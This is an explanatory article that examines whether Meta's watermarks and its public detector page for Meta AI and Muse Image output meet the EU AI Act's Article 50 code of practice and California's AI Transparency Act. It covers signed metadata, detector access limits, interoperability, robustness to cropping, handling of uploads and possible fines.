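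Content Seal can serve as the watermark, but Meta's case is weaker on metadata. C2PA Content Credentials would meet the requirement, but the plain IPTC field that Meta AI writes would not, because it is unsigned. In March, Indicator found that content from meta.ai did not seem to carry Content Credentials, and Meta is not known to have announced a change since.

Meta also has to deal with the text its chatbot writes. The code requires a watermark in any free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. Meta has published a suitable tool, TextSeal, but no known statement shows that Meta AI's answers carry its watermark.

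Signatories must also try to keep metadata that is already in a file. If a photographer uploads a picture with a signed camera record and asks Meta AI to remove a lamp post, Meta may update the record to reflect the edit but should not deliberately discard it. The code only recommends that social networks keep this metadata, so Instagram could remove the record when somebody posts the picture and still comply with this part of the code.

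Another promise is not to release or advertise tools meant to defeat the marks. Meta's WMForger can remove and forge watermarks, but it probably does not break this promise, because Meta presents it as a testing tool and the code encourages such testing.

### A free detector for the public

Under the code, anyone who may come across a system's output must be able to check it for free, so if the public may see the content, the detector must be public. The identification page meets this basic requirement for pictures that carry Content Seal.

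It is less clear whether the page covers enough kinds of content. It accepts images, video and audio but is not known to check text. The code allows companies to restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because their results are less reliable. Meta therefore does not have to offer a public text check, but it would still need to give those experts access to a text detector.

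The daily limit on checks is harder to reconcile with the code. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage limits as a protection against attacks, so Meta can restrict ordinary users. But fact-checkers, news organisations, independent researchers, universities and civil society groups must have free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests", and Meta is not known to offer them such access. Engadget encountered the limit in July, before the rules applied, and Meta may have changed it since. If the limit still applies to everyone, it conflicts with the code Meta signed.

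Under the code, a company can give outsiders access to its detector by publishing a specification, releasing software or running an online service with an API. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload images by hand to each company's system, and it expects the code to let others build automated tools. Meta offers a web page but no known API. For Content Credentials, it could rely on existing public C2PA readers.

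Users must be able to download a signed copy of the result that includes a hash of the file, the time of the check, and the detector's address or another identifier. A newspaper could use this to prove what the detector had reported about a picture on the day of publication. The reports about Meta's page describe only a tick or a cross on the screen and do not mention a download.

The result must also identify the kind of mark it is based on and include any other information the mark contains. "Meta AI watermark found" meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on Content Seal's payload, which Meta has not described. If the payload included the date Muse Image made a picture, for example, the page would have to show it.

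Finally, a signatory that closes a detector must replace it with one that works at least as well and still recognises older marked content. This requirement fits poorly with Reinisch's description of the page as a "research demo". Meta might argue that the demo is not the detector it promised under the code, but it would then have to provide another one.

### What happens to uploaded files

People may want to check pictures they would not otherwise share, such as a leaked photograph or a picture of a child. The code therefore requires companies to delete uploads permanently as soon as the check is finished. A company may keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse.

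The company also may not use an upload for unrelated purposes, except for security, for keeping the detector working, or for feedback or improvements that the user has agreed to. The code encourages but does not require companies to accept a reduced version of a file that does not reveal what the picture shows. This would be difficult for a watermark spread across the pixels.

Meta is not known to have said how long the identification page keeps uploads or whether Meta uses them for anything else. An outsider cannot find out by testing the page, because it would give the same answer whether Meta deleted the picture or stored it. A journalist with a confidential source would need a written policy for this page, and preferably an independent audit.

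### Detectors that work together

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it possible to check a picture without trying each company's detector in turn. Bontcheva and colleagues offer several ways to do this:

- Companies can give their detectors a standard interface. A single website could then send a picture to each detector and collect the answers.
- They can add a signpost to the content, a publicly readable signal that identifies the right detector.
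- They can build a shared detector that any signatory may join.
- They can use another method that works comparably well.

None of these options would force Meta to replace Content Seal with Google's SynthID. A standard interface is probably the easiest for Meta because it leaves the watermark unchanged, but it could mean sending a private picture to several companies when only one can recognise it. A signpost avoids this but may require another signal in the pixels. That signal could interfere with Content Seal, and the code forbids solutions that weaken other watermarks.

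According to Engadget's July report, Content Seal was not compatible with SynthID or C2PA. Meta is not known to have announced which method it will use, and at the start of December it had about two months left. Before that deadline, once Article 50(2) applies to a system, its provider must publish information on how others can connect to its watermark detector. Meta is not known to have published this information.

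The February date binds only signatories. The Act requires marks and detectors to be interoperable, among other things, as far as is technically feasible, but it sets no separate date for interoperability.

### Whether the watermark is robust enough

The code requires a company's marks and detectors to withstand ordinary edits such as cropping, screenshots, compression, rotation, and printing and scanning. It does not set a maximum miss rate. Companies have to meet the standard "to the extent technically feasible" and keep up with the state of the art.

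In July, before the law applied, Reuters found that the page missed 55% of cropped pictures. If the page still performed as badly, Meta could argue that heavy cropping removes too much of the signal. That argument would be weaker for milder crops, because Meta's own research found that Pixel Seal stayed readable after a crop to half the picture. A detector that often failed on such crops would be behind the state of the art.

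The code assesses all of a company's marks together, so signed metadata might make up for a damaged watermark, but only if the metadata survived the edit.

Companies must measure their detectors' error rates before launch and regularly afterwards. They have to test unmarked content as well as their own, and consider attackers who copy or remove marks. Authorities can ask for the documentation, but the code does not require companies to publish it. Regulators may therefore learn Content Seal's miss rate and false positive rate while the people who use the page do not.

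### Whether the EU rules already apply to Muse Image

No known source shows that Meta has launched Muse Image in the EU. Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* described the model as available in the United States, and Verdict reported a release in "select countries". The Decoder doubted in July that the function for using other people's Instagram photos would reach the EU in its original form. Meta withdrew that function within days, which removed one obstacle to a European launch.

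Meta's deadline depends on when it launched Muse Image in the EU. Under the Act, a company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU, so the American launch on 7 July would not count. If Meta launched Muse Image in the EU before 2 August, it had until 2 December to comply, but if it launched there later, it had to comply from the day of launch.

The Act might apply even without an EU launch. PPC Land notes that it covers non-EU companies if people use their systems' output inside the EU. It is unclear whether this includes a picture someone makes in Texas and posts on Instagram, where a user in Lisbon sees it.

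Meta made at least two relevant changes between July and 2 December. The identification page began to accept video, audio and web addresses, and on 2 December Instagram and Facebook announced their stricter labelling rule. That date matches the EU deadline, but the rule concerns what users declare when they post, not the marks that Meta adds to its own output, which are the subject of Article 50(2). No known announcement from that period covers signed metadata, an API or unlimited access for researchers.

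### Supervision and fines

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces Article 50 for AI systems built into very large online platforms, a legal category that includes Facebook and Instagram. It also has sole responsibility for AI systems based on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. Meta would therefore deal mainly with one regulator instead of a separate authority in each country. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to reply.

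The AI Office can demand information from a company, inspect its premises and order it to make changes. It can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding, which could make parts of a voluntary code enforceable against that company.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. PPC Land reports that Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, annual revenue would be about $225 billion, and 3% of that is nearly $6.8 billion. This is a rough estimate because the maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, and an actual fine could be far lower.

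If a company ignores an order, the AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. At the same rate of revenue, this would be about $31 million a day. Breaking a promise in the code does not by itself lead to a fine, because penalties are for breaches of the Act. Meta could leave out one of the code's measures and try to show that it complied with Article 50 another way. No decision against Meta under Article 50 is known.

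### California's AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. It applies to companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users and make it publicly accessible in the state. Meta AI is well above this threshold.

Such a company must offer a free public tool that checks whether its system created or altered an image, video or audio file. People must be able to upload a file or enter a web address, and other software must be able to use the tool through an API. The tool must show the information it finds about the content's origin without revealing personal information. The company must not keep uploads for longer than it needs to comply with the law. The duty does not cover text.

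By August, Meta's page matched this description in the file types it accepted and in allowing web addresses. The clearest apparent gap is the lack of an API. California permits reasonable limits on access if they address a demonstrable risk to the security or integrity of the AI system. Protecting the watermark from attackers might justify the daily limit, but reducing costs would not, and Meta has not explained the limit.

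The law is more specific than Article 50 about what the hidden mark must convey. Where feasible and reasonable, the mark should give the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. It can hold these details or link to a permanent web page that does. A tick on Meta's page shows only the company's name. Meta may store the other details somewhere the page does not read, the page may read them without showing them, or Meta may not record them. Companies must also give users the option of adding a visible label.

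The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single breach lasting a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, much less than the maximum EU fine. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can bring cases.

SB 942 was due to start on 1 January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August, the same day as Article 50. No known source from late 2026 confirms that the law is in force without further changes. Since California has already moved the date once, a company should check the current code before relying on the August date.

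The July launch came less than four weeks before both laws were due to apply, so Meta may have had them in mind, but no known source shows that either law led it to build the page. Reinisch instead linked the page to the labelling policy that Meta announced in February 2024.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 also requires large online platforms to look for origin information that follows widely adopted standards, show users that it is available and avoid knowingly removing it. Instagram would have to read C2PA records reliably, which it did not appear to do in Indicator's March audit. The duties may not cover Content Seal, because a proprietary watermark is not a widely adopted standard.
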